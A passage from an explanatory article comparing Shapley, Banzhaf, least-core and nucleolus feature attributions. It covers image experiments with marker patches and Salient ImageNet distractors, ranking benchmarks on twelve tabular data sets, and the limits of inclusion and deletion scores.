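However, the experiment doesn't test the theorem's mechanism, which relies on the constraint for one coalition, the complete picture without the marker. The least-core program used 6,400 coalitions, chosen by tossing a coin for each patch, plus the empty and full ones. Each draw had a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of producing the coalition the theorem relies on, so the program almost certainly left it out. The least-core credits instead reflect pictures with about half the patches visible, which also dominate the Banzhaf value.

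A second experiment treats the whole marker as one player and varies how much of the picture is visible on average. It does this with weighted Banzhaf values, which include each of the other patches with probability p.

| p | Gap to the least core, ResNet-50 | Gap to the least core, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.457 | 1.742 |
| 0.35 | 0.243 | 1.208 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.610 |
| 0.65 | −0.030 | 0.132 |
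| 0.8 | −0.145 | −0.093 |

As the paper predicts, the marker gets less credit when more of the picture is visible. For both networks, some p between 0.5 and 0.8 gives the marker the same average credit as the least core. An analyst who cares mainly about nearly complete pictures could therefore keep using a semivalue and give large coalitions more weight.

#### Natural images

For photographs, the researchers used Salient ImageNet, in which people have marked features that aren't part of the main object. They looked for marked regions that raise the score in weak contexts and lower it in strong ones. The controls were randomly placed regions that affect the score but don't show this reversal. They compared the Shapley value with the egalitarian least core, again computed from sampled coalitions, but didn't compute Banzhaf values.

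| Network and regions | Number | Shapley | Least core | Shapley higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, distractors | 354 | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, controls | 200 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16, distractors | 108 | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16, controls | 200 | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

In one photograph of a stove, the Shapley value of the fire is 3.60, while the least core assigns it 0.85. When much of the rest of the stove is visible, adding the fire lowers the score from 9.00 to 7.80.

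The pattern is consistent across both networks, but regions were chosen as distractors because their effect changes from positive to negative, and as controls partly because it doesn't. *Seeing Through Distractions* acknowledges that the results describe the selected regions, not ImageNet images in general. The results also don't show how often such regions occur.

Some of the reversal could also be regression to the mean, because the selection sorts contexts by the score they had before the region was added. When anything in the image changes, an unusually high score will tend to fall and an unusually low one will tend to rise. A region with no average effect can therefore appear helpful in weak contexts and harmful in strong ones.

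Giving distractors less credit is also not clearly better. The workshop version of *Seeing Through Distractions* describes the least core's attribution to distractors as "more appropriate", while the full paper calls the least core complementary to the Shapley value. Someone who wants to know what supports the stove score in the complete photograph has reason to prefer the least core's lower credit for the fire. An auditor looking for shortcuts wants to know that the network uses fire as evidence of a stove, which the Shapley value makes easier to see. The paper suggests that a large gap between the two attributions may reveal a shortcut, which is useful for both purposes.

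### Which rule ranks features best?

The comparisons above measure how much the rules differ. To decide which rule is better, researchers often score each rule's ranking of the features. An *inclusion score*, the ranking score described earlier, is the sum of the worths as features join in order, and higher is better. A *deletion score* measures how quickly the output changes when the most important features are removed first.

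Li and colleagues trained one model of five boosted trees on each of 12 data sets and scored the rankings for 100 predictions per model. They used the same tree-dependent game as Karczmarz and colleagues. They mainly wanted to test their own nonlinear rules, but the results also let us compare the Banzhaf value, Beta Shapley values and the egalitarian least core. The highest of these three scores is in bold.

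| Data | Features | Banzhaf | Best Beta Shapley | Egalitarian least core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPSP (gestures) | 32 | **10.32** | 10.28 | 10.19 |
| FOTP (theorem proving) | 51 | **31.52** | 30.56 | 30.08 |
| wave_energy | 48 | **17.77** | 17.65 | 17.16 |
| jannis | 54 | 24.53 | 24.21 | **25.19** |
| spambase | 57 | 26.67 | **26.83** | 26.14 |
| superconduct | 81 | 31.58 | 31.64 | **31.95** |
| letter | 16 | 1.85 | 1.44 | **2.14** |
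| pendigits | 16 | 4.78 | 4.52 | **4.82** |
| EES (eye state) | 14 | 4.35 | **4.44** | 4.06 |
| WQW (white wine) | 11 | **2.84** | 2.68 | 2.79 |
| elevators | 18 | 8.01 | 8.12 | **8.15** |
| credit | 10 | **3.37** | 3.36 | 3.13 |

The Banzhaf value and the egalitarian least core each win five times, and Beta Shapley wins twice. Many of the differences are around 1%. On the six data sets with more than 30 features, the least core is computed from sampled coalitions while the other two are computed exactly, which puts the least core at a disadvantage.

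The table has no separate column for the ordinary Shapley value, which is one of the ten Beta Shapley candidates. It reports only the best candidate's score, so the ordinary Shapley value's score can't be higher than that. The Banzhaf value therefore beats the ordinary Shapley value on at least eight data sets, and the egalitarian least core beats it on at least six. The table doesn't show how they compare on the other data sets.

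One of the nonlinear rules, which minimises the fifth power of the errors, scores higher than the Banzhaf value on 11 of the 12 data sets. No method scores highest on every data set. The test didn't include the nucleolus, and the scores of the egalitarian least core are a poor substitute, since that rule can give equal credit to features that receive different credit under the nucleolus.

### What inclusion and deletion scores can show

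When features overlap, the best ranking can differ between the two kinds of score. In the flats example, suppose the deletion score is the sum of the worths that remain after each removal, so lower is better.

| Ranking | Inclusion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| area, district, rooms | 60 + 80 + 85 = 225 | 68 + 50 + 0 = 118 |
| area, rooms, district | 60 + 65 + 85 = 210 | 68 + 10 + 0 = 78 |

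The first ranking still has the best inclusion score, but the second has the best deletion score. Once area is removed, rooms are its main replacement, so removing them next improves the deletion score. Adding rooms right after area worsens the inclusion score because the two features overlap.

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the nucleolus all produce the second ranking. All three rules would look flawed to an analyst who used only inclusion scores and perfect to one who used only deletion scores. Neither score can distinguish the three rules, because both ignore the size of the credits.

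For the phone model, Delbianco and Tohmé set features to their average in order of importance and measured the mean absolute change in the prediction, so a higher score is better here. The nucleolus, mean absolute SHAP and LIME all scored 0.980, compared with 0.666 for a random order. Their scores match because they rank the features identically. The test does not measure differences in the amount of credit, although LIME gives the primary camera more than twice as much as the nucleolus does.

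On the retail forecaster, the rankings differ, and the nucleolus scored highest:

| Ranking by | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| nucleolus | 0.412 |
| Tree SHAP | 0.390 |
| Shapley value of the variance game | 0.380 |
| random order | 0.325 |

This is modest evidence for the nucleolus, from one model and 150 predictions. Margin probably contributes to the result. It ranks third by absolute credit under the nucleolus and thirteenth under the Shapley value, so it is removed much earlier under the nucleolus ranking. Setting margin to its average while price and cost keep their real values describes an order that could not exist, and any resulting jump in the forecast counts as a success.

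The scores also depend on how the test removes features. For example, the model f = x₁ doesn't use x₂, an exact copy of x₁. If the test sets removed features to a fixed baseline, removing x₁ changes the output and removing x₂ does not, so x₁ should rank first. If the test infers removed features from the known ones, removing either copy alone has no effect, and both rankings get the same score. A deletion test therefore can't settle whether x₂ deserves credit, because the choice of removal method already determines the answer.
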